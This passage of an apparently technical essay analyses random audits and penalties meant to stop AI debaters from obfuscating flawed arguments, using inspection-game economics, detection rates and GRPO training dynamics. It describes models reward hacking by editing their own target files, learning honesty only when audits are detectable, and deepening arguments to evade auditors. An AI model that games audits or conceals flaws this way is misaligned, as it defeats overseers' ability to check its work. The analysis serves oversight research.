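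Each check that finds that the sender told the truth makes the receiver more confident that the sender is honest, so the receiver checks less often. Audits can pick up again, and Lukyanov attributes these bursts to recent behaviour or changed conditions that make deception more attractive. Detected deceptions cluster after the bursts. The sender deceives only when it thinks the receiver is unlikely to be vigilant, and a single period without a check proves that the receiver is not the type that always checks.

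In one version of the model, Lukyanov assumes that a visible check deters the sender only briefly, and says that lasting deterrence needs a baseline rate of inspection. Some of the paper's finer results are unreliable, because it is inconsistent about whether a higher cost of checking raises or lowers the level of confidence at which the receiver stops checking. In either case, the receiver's checks taper off as its trust grows, and a development team with a limited budget could easily behave the same way.

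Restarting audits may also be harder than stopping them. Dilmé and Garrett use the cost of reallocating enforcement resources to explain why offending falls for a while after a publicised catch. A developer who has reassigned its auditors, or removed a slow checking system from the training code, faces a similar cost, so it may put off restarting until obfuscation is common again.

### Drawing and timing the audits

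Committing to random audits is in some ways easier in a training run than in a tax office. The developer can write the audit probability into the training code before the run starts, and the code can select audits at random and apply the penalty without anyone deciding case by case.

The code should draw arguments for audit only after both debaters have finished. If it draws them earlier, a debater may see some trace of the choice, such as a different prompt format or a longer word limit, and could learn to be honest only when that trace is present. The judge should also give its verdict before the draw, so that it does not leave difficult cases to the auditor.

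Each argument should have an independent chance of being audited. Fixing the number of audits for the whole run is riskier. In von Stengel's main model, an inspector has a limited number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods, and the other side can count them. With inspector leadership, the other side complies until the inspections run out, then violates in every remaining period, up to the number of violations it intended.

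With ten periods, one inspection and a penalty equal to the reward for a violation, the inspector's best rule is to inspect in the first period with probability 1/11, in the second with probability 1/10 if the inspection is still unused, and so on up to 1/3 in the ninth. If the inspection is still unused after that, the inspector uses it in the tenth. Even under this rule, the inspection has a 9/11 chance (about 82%) of being used before the last period, which leaves the other side free to violate in that period.

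Independent draws never run out in this way, and the total number of audits is still predictable. At a 2% audit rate, a batch of 1,000 arguments produces 20 audits on average and usually between 11 and 29. Over 100,000 arguments, the total will usually fall within about 90 of 2,000. A quota is harmless, however, if the code waits until every argument in a batch is complete and then picks twenty at random, because no debater in the batch can find out that the audits are used up.

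Purely random audits make no use of well-founded suspicions. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with a state environmental regulator in India to raise inspections to the prescribed minimum at a randomly chosen set of industrial plants. These plants became more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards, but the regulator was no more likely to identify extreme polluters. One explanation is that inspectors already had a good idea which plants were worst, so the extra visits went mostly to less serious cases.

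Giving auditors full discretion is also a problem, because a debater may learn what attracts their attention and avoid it. Inspectors left to themselves also do not choose at random. *Timing of environmental inspections* (Rousseau, 2004) uses the records of textile firms in Flanders to show that the environmental agency's inspections followed a nonrandom pattern. A reasonable compromise is to give every argument the minimum chance of audit needed for deterrence and add further audits for suspicious ones. The extra audits need a separate budget, or the minimum will shrink whenever the auditors are busy with suspicious cases.

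Scheduled audits can be useful for measurement. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) studies a regulator whose inspections both give a firm incentives and reveal its quality. A developer might similarly examine a large sample of arguments at set points in the training run to estimate how much obfuscation remains, while continuing random audits in between. The scheduled reviews should not replace the random audits, because a model that gets no corrections between reviews has plenty of time to learn bad behavior.

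The developer can still edit the code. To make that harder, the developer can reserve computing power for audits before the run begins, require a second person to approve any change to the rule, and log every draw. Von Stengel describes the inspector as using a "roulette wheel" whose probabilities others can verify. Similarly, although the debater cannot read the log, managers and outside reviewers can use it to check whether the audits took place at the promised rate.

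### A debater that never reads the announcement

Inspector leadership assumes that the inspected party knows the audit rule. A document announcing a 2% audit rate has no effect on a debater that never sees it. Unless the developer states the rule in the prompt, the debater can learn about audits only through its rewards.

That takes a lot of experience. With a 2% audit rate and a detection probability of 0.5, audits catch one obfuscated argument in a hundred on average, so a debater must make about 300 of them to have a 95% chance of being caught even once. The difference between slightly more and slightly less than 2% is also far too small to learn this way. Even a statistician who knew the detection probability would need the results of roughly 40,000 obfuscated arguments to tell a 2.1% audit rate from a 1.9% one. A designer who relies on learning should therefore set the rate well above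 the critical value.

In training, the debater learns nothing about the audit rate from its honest arguments, because an audit that finds no flaw leaves the reward unchanged. In Lukyanov's model, by contrast, the sender sees every check, and clean checks build the receiver's reputation for vigilance.

If the developer quietly stops auditing, a debater that has become honest has no way of noticing at first. It stays honest until it happens to produce an obfuscated argument and receives the full gain, and then it does so again. A trained debater may therefore stay honest for some time after the audits end, although a rational one that expected them to end would change its behaviour at once. A few weeks without audits or visible trouble are thus poor evidence that the audits were unnecessary.

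## Measuring how often an audit finds the flaw

The examples so far assumed a detection probability, *d*, of 1 or 0.5. A developer can set the audit probability, *a*, in the training code, but *d* depends on the argument, the auditor and the effort put into each audit. Deterrence depends on the catch rate, *a* × *d*, so a developer who knows only that *a* is 5% cannot yet work out what penalty to set.

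### One false claim among a thousand

Barnes and Christiano use a construction in formal logic to show how small *d* can get. A debater who wants to argue for a false claim, *X*, picks a proposition *A* that has about a 50% chance of being true, then claims both *A* and "if *A*, then *X*". Together these claims imply *X*, so at least one must be false. If *A* is true, the second claim is false. If *A* is false, the first claim is false and the second is true, because logicians count an "if–then" statement as true whenever its first half is false.

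The debater then defends each claim in a similar way. To defend *A*, it picks another even-odds proposition, *B*, and claims "if *B*, then *A*" and "if (if *B*, then *A*), then *A*". Both of these are true when *A* is true, but exactly one is false when *A* is false, and which one depends on whether *B* is true. Each level therefore doubles the number of claims without changing the number of false ones, so exactly one claim on the bottom level is false, however many levels there are.

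A debate ten levels deep has 1,024 claims at the bottom. Suppose the auditor picks 5% of debates and checks one bottom claim at random in each. The catch rate is 0.05 ÷ 1,024, or about 0.005%, so with a gain of 1 the penalty must exceed 20,480. If those audits always found the flaw, a penalty just above 20 would be enough. Each further level doubles the penalty needed, and at twenty levels it is about 21 million. Adding levels takes the debater very little work, because in a recursive debate, where the debaters follow a single branch to the bottom, it writes only two claims per level.

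An auditor that knows the subject can do better than picking at random. To find the false claim, it has to know ten facts: whether *A* is true, then whether *B* is true (or the corresponding proposition in the other branch), and so on. If it gets each one right 90% of the time, independently, it reaches the false claim in 35% of audits, and a penalty of about 58 is enough. At 70% accuracy, it succeeds in under 3% of audits, and the penalty has to exceed about 700. But the debater chose these propositions because it could not tell whether they were true, so an auditor of similar ability will probably have close to 50% accuracy, which is no better than a random check.

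Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a large argument only if a random search would find its flaws. A random search can do this when the argument is fairly small, or when many of its steps would have to be wrong for its conclusion to fail.

### Arguments that a few checks can test

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study a weak verifier checking a long computation by a single powerful AI that may be lying. The computation relies on many answers from an outside source, such as human judgment, that the verifier can consult but not inspect. They call a computation robust if its output stays the same when a small fraction of these answers change.

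If a conclusion stays correct when up to 10% of the steps behind it are wrong, an argument that reaches the wrong conclusion must have errors in more than 10% of its steps. Ten random checks then have at least a 65% chance of finding an error, and thirty have at least a 95% chance, whether the argument has a thousand steps or a million. But if the conclusion depends on every step, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues attribute this negative result to earlier work by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan.

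An auditor must check the AI's questions as well as its answers, because the AI may have asked the wrong questions. For example, confirming that a paper reports a certain result doesn't show that the argument needed that result. Checking the questions is harder when each one depends on earlier answers. In that case, the AI in one of the protocols first sends checksums of its questions and answers, which are short summaries that limit its freedom to change the record later. The verifier then reveals which entries it wants to inspect. Similarly, the code that selects debates for audit does so after both sides have finished.

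Chen and colleagues suggest that people could make many tasks robust through redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against a judge's occasional slips, but less well against a deliberate flaw in an argument that needs all its steps. If the auditor collects three answers for each of 1,000 steps, a debater needs only two wrong answers out of 3,000 to pass off one false step.

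### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes debate rules that put a lower limit on the chance of catching a false argument. In its running example, a claim counts as true if most of the correct papers in a field support it, and the proposer says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so the proposer wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers. A critic who picks one paper at random from the supposed two thirds therefore has at least a 1/4 chance of picking one that was wrongly counted (1/6 divided by 2/3).

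Now suppose the proposer says 50 of 99 papers support the claim. A single wrong paper would overturn the majority, so the critic has to check all 50 to be sure, and one random check might have only a 2% chance of finding the error.

Li and colleagues measure this difference with fractional block sensitivity, written *ρ*. Each subclaim gets a weight, and every set of subclaims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. *ρ* is the smallest possible total weight of all the subclaims under that rule. If 66 of 99 papers support a claim, overturning the majority takes 17 reversals, so each supporting paper gets a weight of 1/17 and *ρ* is 66/17, or about 3.9. If only 50 of the 99 support it, one reversal is enough and *ρ* is 50. For an argument that needs all of its *n* steps, *ρ* is *n*.

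Under these rules, the proposer first breaks its claim into subclaims and states whether each is true. The critic then calculates *ρ*, and the proposer loses at once if *ρ* is above a limit the designer set in advance. Otherwise the critic draws one subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and the debate moves on to that subclaim. After a fixed number of levels, *k*, a human judges the remaining claim.

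The weights guarantee the critic a minimum chance of success. If the proposer's claim is false, reversing its wrong answers to the subclaims would overturn the conclusion, so those subclaims have a combined weight of at least 1 out of a total of at most *ρ*. The draw therefore lands on a wrong answer with probability at least 1/*ρ*. The same bound holds at each later level, so the proposer loses with probability at least 1/*ρ*^*k*.

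The table shows the results for a designer who audits 5% of debates and makes one such descent per audit, with a gain of 1.

| Argument | Chance that one audit catches it | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of papers, one level | at least 1/4 | more than 80 |
| 50 of 99 papers, one level | 1/50 in the worst case | more than 1,000 |
| Two thirds of papers, three levels | at least 1/64 | more than 1,280 |
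| Two thirds of papers, five levels | at least 1/1,024 | more than 20,480 |
| Logic construction, ten levels | 1/1,024 | more than 20,480 |

Five levels of two-thirds majorities are no easier to audit than the logic construction, although they can include far more claims. If each claim has 99 subclaims, the bottom level has about 9.5 billion. A designer who wants a modest penalty therefore has to limit the depth of arguments as well as their sensitivity, or repeat the descent many times in each audit. With three levels, about 190 repetitions catch a false argument 95% of the time, while checking the whole bottom level would mean checking 970,299 claims.

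The main advantage for a scheme of audits and penalties is that the designer knows a minimum value of *d* before training starts. This guarantee assumes that the human judges the final claim correctly and that everyone agrees on how the subclaims combine. Another drawback is that overly sensitive arguments lose even when they are right. Li and colleagues consider this restriction natural where each step rests on fuzzy human judgment, but it rules out ordinary mathematical proofs, in which every step matters.

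They also prove that no other rules can do much better under the same conditions. If every step of an argument with *k* levels has a sensitivity of at least *ρ*, a checker that reaches the right verdict with probability 1 − *ε* must ask for at least (1 − 2*ε*)*ρ*^*k* human judgments. With *ρ* = 4, three levels and 90% reliability, the minimum is 52 judgments. They prove this by finding a set of claims that would overturn the conclusion and that the checker is unlikely to examine.

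This lower bound assumes that the checker can learn whether a bottom claim is true only by asking a human, and that the bottom claims are all different. An auditor with a good sense of where flaws usually lie can do better than the bound on typical arguments. But for any fixed way of choosing where to look, some arrangement of flaws will probably escape, and a debater may learn to produce it.

### The earlier version of the idea

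The notion of sensitivity comes from prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2025. After the critic assigns each subclaim a probability, the proposer must pick one and say whether that probability is too high or too low. The proposer earns a reward only if it gets the direction right.

Suppose one of the proposer's ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. The critic gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one the proposer picks is probably true, so the critic's estimate is off by only 0.1. If the proposer repeats this at the next level, the error shrinks to about 0.01. The reward depends on the size of the error, so the proposer gains very little from a flaw it cannot find.

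An honest proposer also needs protection, because a dishonest critic could cast a little doubt on each of many true subclaims. The method therefore requires arguments to be stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being reversed, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of being reversed. The July 2026 revision of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability. The corrected definition is equivalent to a limit on fractional block sensitivity. Li and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the revision, used this equivalence to arrive at their simpler rules.

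The revision also explains why stability matters for training. If each claim splits into *q* subclaims and the critic picks among them at random, it may take *q*^*k* debates before the critic catches the flaw once. Stable arguments give a useful training signal after about *ρ*^*k* debates, which can be far fewer.

The guarantees are weaker than those of the later protocol. They hold only on average over many questions, so the critic may still lose on particular ones. The critic's winning strategy also depends on what the proposer does, whereas under Li and colleagues' rules the critic can follow the same procedure against every proposer. The 2026 revision therefore recommends updating the critic several times for each update to the proposer, so that the proposer always trains against a well-prepared opponent. The same advice makes sense for an AI auditor.

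### Estimating detection with planted flaws

A real auditor may find flaws more often than these minimums, because it knows the subject, or less often, because it misjudges the steps it checks. A developer can measure *d* by auditing arguments it already knows are flawed.

The simplest way to measure how often an audit finds the flaw is to alter one step of a sound argument and mix the argument in with ordinary ones, so that the auditor does not know which are tests. But an altered step is probably easier to find than a flaw that the debater itself cannot locate. Questions with an answer key provide a better test. The developer assigns the proposer a wrong answer and lets it build the most convincing argument it can. That argument must contain a flaw even if nobody finds it, so the test includes the most difficult flaws. The auditor must not see the key. The developer should count an audit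 as successful only if the auditor names a faulty step, since an auditor could otherwise score 100% by rejecting every argument.

Factoring puzzles like the RSA-2048 example give the developer even more control. The developer can multiply two large primes and ask a debater to argue that the product is prime, so that only the developer knows which ranges contain the factors.

The measurement needs a confidence interval. The table gives exact 95% intervals for several possible results, with the penalties they imply for a 5% audit probability and a gain of 1.

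| Flaws found | Estimate of *d* | 95% confidence interval | Penalty needed at the estimate | Penalty needed at the lower end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 200 | 30% | 24% to 37% | 67 | 84 |
| 6 of 20 | 30% | 12% to 54% | 67 | 168 |
| 1 of 100 | 1% | 0.03% to 5.4% | 2,000 | 79,000 |
| 0 of 100 | 0% | 0% to 3.6% | none is enough | none is enough |

The developer should set the penalty using the lower end of the interval for *d*, because with a rational debater a penalty slightly too small is far worse than one that is too large. The third row shows that a single success proves little. When audits rarely find anything, improving them is a better use of the developer's effort than planting thousands more flaws to measure a tiny *d* precisely.

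An average can also hide large differences between kinds of flaw. The law article *Crime and Punishment in Taxation* observes that the chance of detection varies widely between items on a tax return but penalties don't depend on it, so the expected penalty is especially low for inconspicuous violations. Suppose that audits find 90% of arithmetic slips but only 10% of subtle changes in the meaning of a term, and the test set contains equal numbers of each. The average is 50%, which suggests a penalty just above 40. A debater that relies on changes of meaning then has an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.1 × 40, or 0.2, against a gain of 1. The penalty has to exceed 200 to deter both kinds.

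The same article proposes a penalty that increases when a flaw is better hidden. Someone who hides a false deduction among legitimate ones on the same line of a tax return would pay a fraction of the legitimate amount. In debate, the penalty could grow with the number of sound steps around the flaw. An auditor who checks ten random steps has a 10% chance of finding a single bad step in a 100-step argument and a 1% chance in a 1,000-step argument. At a 5% audit probability, a penalty slightly above 2 for every step in the argument would deter the flaw in both cases, but it would also make the penalty much larger when a long, honest argument is mistakenly judged to be flawed.

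### Many shallow audits or a few deep ones

An auditor with a fixed budget can make each audit more thorough only by doing fewer of them. Rablen (2012), in *Audit Probability Versus Effectiveness*, analyses this trade-off for a tax authority that cannot change the fine. The authority announces how many taxpayers it will audit and how thoroughly, and taxpayers then decide how much income to declare. Extra labour makes an audit more effective, but with diminishing returns, because auditors find the obvious evasion first.

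In this model, an authority with enough money to stop all evasion does so most cheaply by auditing everyone lightly. An authority with less money cannot stop all evasion. If it wants to maximise revenue, it conducts more audits, and shallower ones, than would maximise compliance, because it also earns money from the evasion it catches. The developer should therefore set both the frequency and the depth of audits, instead of leaving the depth to an auditor rewarded for finding flaws.

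Debate can avoid diminishing returns, however. The next table compares three audit depths for 1,000-step arguments, all with the same average budget of ten checked steps per argument. Each entry is the catch rate, *a* × *d*.

| Kind of flaw | 10 steps of every argument | 100 steps of 10% of arguments | All 1,000 steps of 1% of arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step in ten is wrong | 65% | 10% | 1% |
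| One step is wrong | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Two distant steps contradict each other | 0.009% | 0.1% | 1% |

Shallow audits are far better when only widespread error would overturn the conclusion, because the auditor is likely to find an error early and gains nothing by reading on. Depth makes no difference when the flaw is a single bad step that the auditor recognises on reading it. Deep audits are better when the auditor has to see two parts of an argument together to find the flaw, as when a term changes meaning between step 40 and step 900.

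A developer can tell which case applies by auditing the same set of planted flaws at several depths. If auditors find more than ten times as many flaws with ten times the labour, deeper audits are worth the extra work. The answer may differ between kinds of flaw, and the developer could then combine a light check of many arguments with a full examination of a few.

### Heavier penalties can make flaws harder to find

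The estimate of *d* may not stay accurate for long. In Becker's model only the enforcer sets the probability of detection, but in Malik (1990), *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, offenders can spend effort on reducing it, so the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best. If offenders can do this, raising *F* may lower *d*.

Sanchirico (2006) states in *Detection Avoidance* that a penalty discourages a violation but also encourages those who still commit it to hide it more carefully. A longer sentence for securities fraud, for example, deters some fraud but leads the remaining fraudsters to put more effort into concealing theirs.

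The logic construction shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose the auditor checks one random bottom claim in 5% of debates. The debater can add any number of levels, but each one lowers its reward by 0.02 because the judge finds longer arguments less convincing. The table shows the debater's best choice when its gain before these reductions is 1.

| Penalty | Best number of levels | Detection probability | Debater's average net gain |
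|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 1 in 128 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 1 in 2,048 | 0.76 |
| 10,000 | 14 | 1 in 16,384 | 0.69 |
| 1,000,000 | 21 | 1 in 2,097,152 | 0.56 |

Each time the penalty rises, the debater adds a few levels to its argument, and its expected loss from audits stays close to 0.03. Even a penalty of a million does not deter this debater, although a designer who had measured *d* at 1 in 128 would expect 10,000 to be ample. If the rules limited arguments to seven levels, a penalty of about 2,200 would be enough.

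Sanchirico argues that punishing concealment works relatively poorly because it gives offenders a reason to hide the concealment too. A penalty for needlessly long arguments, for example, might teach debaters to make the padding look necessary. He prefers procedures that make concealment difficult by exploiting people's limited memory and the mistrust between accomplices.

The limits on depth and sensitivity are rules of this kind. Another is Barnes and Christiano's cross-examination. The developer saves a copy of the debater each time it makes a claim, and the opponent can later question that copy, which has no information about the branch the debate then followed. A dishonest debater must therefore settle every detail in advance or risk contradicting itself. Cross-examination does not solve obfuscation, but it makes it harder for a debater to change its story after seeing what the opponent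 is probing.

Detection also depends on the auditor's effort. Distefano and Reito (2025), in *Catch Laffer If You Can*, model tax evasion as a contest between the taxpayer's concealment and the agency's auditing. When the tax rate is low, auditing brings in too little to justify much effort, so detection is unlikely and the taxpayer always tries to evade. Debaters might similarly obfuscate in debates that look unimportant if the developer gives those debates only cursory audits.

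The detection probability *d* can fall during training even if the model never plans to conceal anything. In the earlier example, audits found 90% of arithmetic slips and 10% of changes of meaning. If penalties eliminate the slips first, leaving only changes of meaning, *d* drops from 50% to 10%, although neither the auditor nor the debater has changed its methods.

The developer therefore needs to repeat the measurement periodically with fresh arguments from the current debater, again by assigning it wrong answers to questions with known answers. These test debates should not affect the debater's reward, or they would train it to beat the audit. Re-auditing a fixed set of old flaws also helps to identify why the detection rate has changed. If the auditor still finds the old flaws but misses more of the new ones, the debater's arguments have become harder to audit. If it misses more of both,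 the auditor has probably become worse.

Suppose the audit probability is 5%, the penalty is 100 and the gain is 1, so deterrence requires *d*, the probability that an audit finds the flaw, to be above 20%. Early in training, audits find 60 of 200 flaws, and the whole confidence interval lies above 20%. Later they find 45 of 200. The estimate of 22.5% is still above the threshold, but the interval runs from 17% to 29%, so the developer can no longer be confident that obfuscation is deterred. Raising the penalty to about 120 would cover the low end of the interval, but if heavier penalties made the flaws harder to find, deeper audits or a stricter limit on sensitive arguments would be a better response.

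## How a rare penalty reaches the model in training

Suppose a developer has measured the detection probability and chosen a penalty for which *a* × *d* × *F* is well above *g*. A rational debater would stop obfuscating, but a debater in training isn't shown this inequality. It receives scores, which a training algorithm uses to make small changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes. Much of the penalty's effect can be lost in this process.

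### From a score to a change in the model

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses policy gradients. The policy is the set of probabilities with which the model writes each possible response. A training step has four parts:

1. The model writes a batch of arguments.
2. The judge's verdicts and any audits give each argument a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts a baseline, often the average reward of several attempts at the same question. The result is the argument's advantage.
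4. The algorithm changes the parameters so that arguments with positive advantages become more likely and arguments with negative advantages become less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

In symbols, the parameters move by

*η* × Σ *A*ᵢ ∇ log π(*y*ᵢ).

Here *A*ᵢ is the advantage of argument *y*ᵢ, and π(*y*ᵢ) is the probability that the model writes it. The gradient, ∇ log π(*y*ᵢ), is the direction of change that makes the argument more likely, and the learning rate *η* sets the size of the step.

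Now imagine a debater with a single parameter, its log-odds of obfuscating, and let *x* be the resulting probability. For this debater, the gradient is 1 − *x* for an obfuscated argument and −*x* for an honest one. An honest argument earns *H*, and an obfuscated one earns *H* + *g* − *pF* on average. If we weight each kind of argument by how often it occurs, the average push towards obfuscation is

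*x*(1 − *x*)(*H* + *g* − *pF*) − (1 − *x*)*xH* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*g* − *pF*).

Since *x*(1 − *x*) is never negative, obfuscation becomes less likely on average exactly when *pF* exceeds *g*. This is Becker's condition, and here it holds for a learner that has no information about audits.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, prove a similar result for models of any size. They study tasks where a quick test accepts some responses that a stronger test would reject. If the algorithm changes the rewards only by subtracting the group average, the audit scheme affects the average update only through one number for each cheating response, its chance of an audit multiplied by the drop in reward that follows. A 1% chance of losing 100 therefore gives the same average update as a 10% chance of losing 10.

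However, this holds only for an average at one moment in training. A real run has a limited number of updates, and common algorithms do much more to the rewards than subtract an average.

### Ten corrections against 4,990 rewards

Suppose a run contains 100,000 debates, the proposer obfuscates in 5% of them, the audit probability is 1%, and auditors find the flaw in 20% of the obfuscated arguments they check. Assume for simplicity that the obfuscation rate stays constant. Of the 5,000 obfuscated arguments, 50 go to audit and auditors find the flaw in 10. The proposer collects the full gain from the other 4,990.

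The catch rate is 0.2%, so with a gain of 1 the penalty must exceed 500 to deter obfuscation. A cautious developer might double that to 1,000. Over the whole run, obfuscation then gains 5,000 and loses about 10,000 on average, from ten catches. But the number of catches varies by chance. In about 3% of such runs, auditors catch four or fewer cases, and obfuscation gains more than it loses even though the penalty is twice what Becker's condition requires.

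The corrections are also very unevenly spread. With 256 debates in each training step, the run has 391 steps, and at least 381 of them contain no catch. Each of those steps makes obfuscation a little more likely.

The model may also learn the wrong thing from ten examples. The penalty lowers the probability of the whole argument, including its sound steps, subject and style, because the algorithm has no information about which part was wrong. With thousands of caught arguments, these accidental features would average out. With only ten, if seven happen to be about geometry, the model may learn to avoid a way of writing about geometry. But a model might also generalise well from a few caught arguments and stop using a whole family of tricks. The calculation treats obfuscation as a single habit, so it can't be used to predict which will happen.

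### How many catches it takes to see the average

The effect of chance has a simple formula. Write the penalty as *F* = *k* × *g*/*p*, so that *k* is the safety margin over Becker's condition. The average payoff from obfuscation, compared with honesty, is then −(*k* − 1)*g*. Individual payoffs vary around this average with a standard deviation of about *kg*/√*p* when *p* is small. Over *n* obfuscated arguments, the standard error of the average is *kg*/√(*pn*). For the average to lie at least two standard errors below zero, we need

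*pn* ≥ 4*k*² ÷ (*k* − 1)².

The left-hand side is the expected number of catches, and the right-hand side does not depend on *p*. With *k* = 2, it takes 16 catches to tell that obfuscation loses on average, however rare audits are. It takes 484 with *k* = 1.1 and 9 with *k* = 3, and no safety margin reduces the number below 4.

The next table applies this to a debater that obfuscates 5% of the time, with *d* = 20%, *g* = 1 and *k* = 2.

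| Audit probability | Penalty | Debates needed for 16 catches | Audits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 16,000 | 1,600 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 160,000 | 1,600 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1.6 million | 1,600 |

Making audits rarer saves no money here, because the developer still pays for 1,600 audits and also pays for a longer training run. This undermines the main attraction of Becker's policy, which relies on a rational debater responding to the stated probability without having to be caught.

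Training does not involve a formal test of statistical significance; an algorithm can instead take small steps and let the errors cancel. The steps must be small enough that the model hardly changes while those 16 catches accumulate. If the learning rate is too high, obfuscation may become the model's usual behavior before the first catch.

A lemma in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) gives the same minimum by a different argument. If a reward is nonzero only when a rare event occurs, the signal-to-noise ratio of a single sample is at most the square root of the event's probability. In the example with 1% audits, a debate has a one in 10,000 chance of containing an obfuscated argument that an audit exposes, so the ratio is at most 0.01. Averaging over *n* debates multiplies the ratio by √*n*. Raising it to 2 takes 40,000 debates, which contain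 four catches on average.

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning outside debate. Ecoffet and André (2021), in *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events*, studied agents looking for a partner to cooperate with when most candidates would never cooperate. Policy gradient methods performed poorly because rare events provided little gradient information. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep the better ones, were unaffected by how rare the events were. The rare event in that study was a reward, not a punishment, which makes the problem harder in one respect because the agent has no other signal to follow, whereas a debater has one that pushes it towards obfuscation.

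*Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) estimated the probability of rare failures with orders of magnitude fewer samples by steering the simulated environment towards those failures. This works when a simulator can produce failures on demand. An auditor who could steer towards hidden flaws that easily would already have a high probability of detecting them.

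### Dividing by the standard deviation

A more serious problem comes from a widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of responses. To calculate each response's advantage, the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from that response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. The division keeps advantages on a similar scale whether rewards range from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 1,000, so it also obscures the size of a penalty.

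Take a group of 16 arguments, of which 15 are honest and all earn the same reward. The remaining one is obfuscated. If it escapes, it earns *g* more than the others. Its reward is then 15*g*/16 above the group average, and the standard deviation is √15 × *g*/16, so its advantage is √15, or about +3.87. If an audit exposes it, it earns *F* − *g* less than the others. For any *F* above *g*, the same arithmetic gives −√15. The average advantage is therefore

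√15 × (1 − 2*p*).

Obfuscation becomes more common unless auditors catch it more than half the time. This threshold does not depend on *F* or *g*, so it is the same for a penalty of 2 as for a penalty of a million. If an audit finds the flaw only 20% of the time, even auditing every argument does not deter the debater.

The next table compares this with an algorithm that subtracts the average but leaves out the division. The gain is 1 and the catch rate is 1%.

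| Method | Penalty | Advantage if it escapes | Advantage if caught | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With division | 2 | +3.87 | −3.87 | +3.80 |
| With division | 200 | +3.87 | −3.87 | +3.80 |
| With division | 20,000 | +3.87 | −3.87 | +3.80 |
| Without division | 2 | +0.94 | −0.94 | +0.92 |
| Without division | 200 | +0.94 | −187 | −0.94 |
| Without division | 20,000 | +0.94 | −18,749 | −187 |

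*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proves that no advantage in a group of size *G* can exceed √(*G* − 1) in either direction. For a group of 16, the limit is 3.87, or 3.75 in software that uses a slightly different standard deviation. The paper also shows that as one reward becomes more extreme, the differences between all the other advantages shrink toward zero. When one argument in a group receives a very heavy penalty, an honest argument and an obfuscated one that escaped the penalty therefore get almost the same positive advantage.

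The size of the gain disappears in the same way. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a recommendation system in which a list containing an item named by one of 40 respondents can get the same advantage as a list containing an item named by all 40. Likewise, in a debate with eight votes, obfuscation that wins one extra vote could get the same boost as obfuscation that wins eight. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that when a group has only two members, the division leaves only the sign of the difference between their rewards.

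When catches are rare, the conclusion holds even if the group contains more obfuscated arguments. Suppose all honest arguments earn one reward and all uncaught obfuscated arguments earn a higher one. A bound proved by Li, Wang and colleagues implies that the average push favours obfuscation whenever a group has a better than even chance of containing no catch. At a catch rate of 1%, a group with 15 obfuscated arguments has an 86% chance of containing no catch. If all 16 arguments are obfuscated, audits cannot shift the model towards honesty, with or without the division, because the advantages in a group always add up to zero.

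### When honest rewards vary

The threshold of one half depends on all honest arguments earning the same reward. In practice, some honest arguments persuade the judge better than others, which increases the standard deviation of rewards in groups where no argument is caught. An obfuscated argument that escapes therefore gets a smaller advantage, while a very heavy penalty still produces an advantage close to −√15.

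If obfuscation raises the reward by one standard deviation of honest rewards, an obfuscated argument that escapes the audit in a group of 16 gets an advantage of about +0.94, and the break-even catch rate falls from 50% to about 20%. If the gain is a tenth of that standard deviation, the break-even rate is 2.4%. A catch rate of 1% deters obfuscation only when the gain is below about 4% of the standard deviation. Rare audits could therefore discourage obfuscation that barely raises the reward, but not the kinds that developers worry about most.

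Larger groups help somewhat. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) notes that the largest possible advantage grows from 1.5 with four scores to about 14 with 200. When the gain from cheating equals the standard deviation of honest rewards, going from 16 arguments per question to 200 would lower the break-even catch rate from about 20% to about 7%. But few developers would want to generate 200 debates for every question.

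### Evidence from audited training runs

The experiments by Li, Wang and colleagues come close to testing these calculations. In one task, a three-billion-parameter model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. It could cheat by changing the target in its own solution file, and it did so in about a quarter of its responses when the audits began.

One scheme audited 28% of accepted responses at random. A response caught cheating received a reward of −5.94 instead of 1.2. Since cheating earned 1.0 more than an ordinary failure and the audits were reliable, the expected penalty was twice the gain. Over the last ten of 40 training steps, the cheating rate was 0.8% without the division by the standard deviation and still 19% with it. Only one run used the division, but the difference is large and in the direction the theory predicts.

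A second task used programming problems and a four-billion-parameter model, with groups of 16 responses and the division in place. Audits covered 40% of accepted responses and the penalty for exposure was 15, so the expected penalty was again twice the gain, which was 3. Cheating persisted in both runs when a lottery selected whole groups for audit. When the lottery selected individual responses, cheating nearly disappeared in one run and ended at 13.7% in the other.

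A lottery over whole groups leaves 60% of them without penalties, so cheating in those groups is fully reinforced. When the lottery selects individual responses, a group with eight cheating responses has a 98% chance of containing at least one that is caught, and the heavy penalty shrinks the advantages of those that weren't caught. But at a catch rate of 1%, that chance is only 8%, so individual selection would help little.

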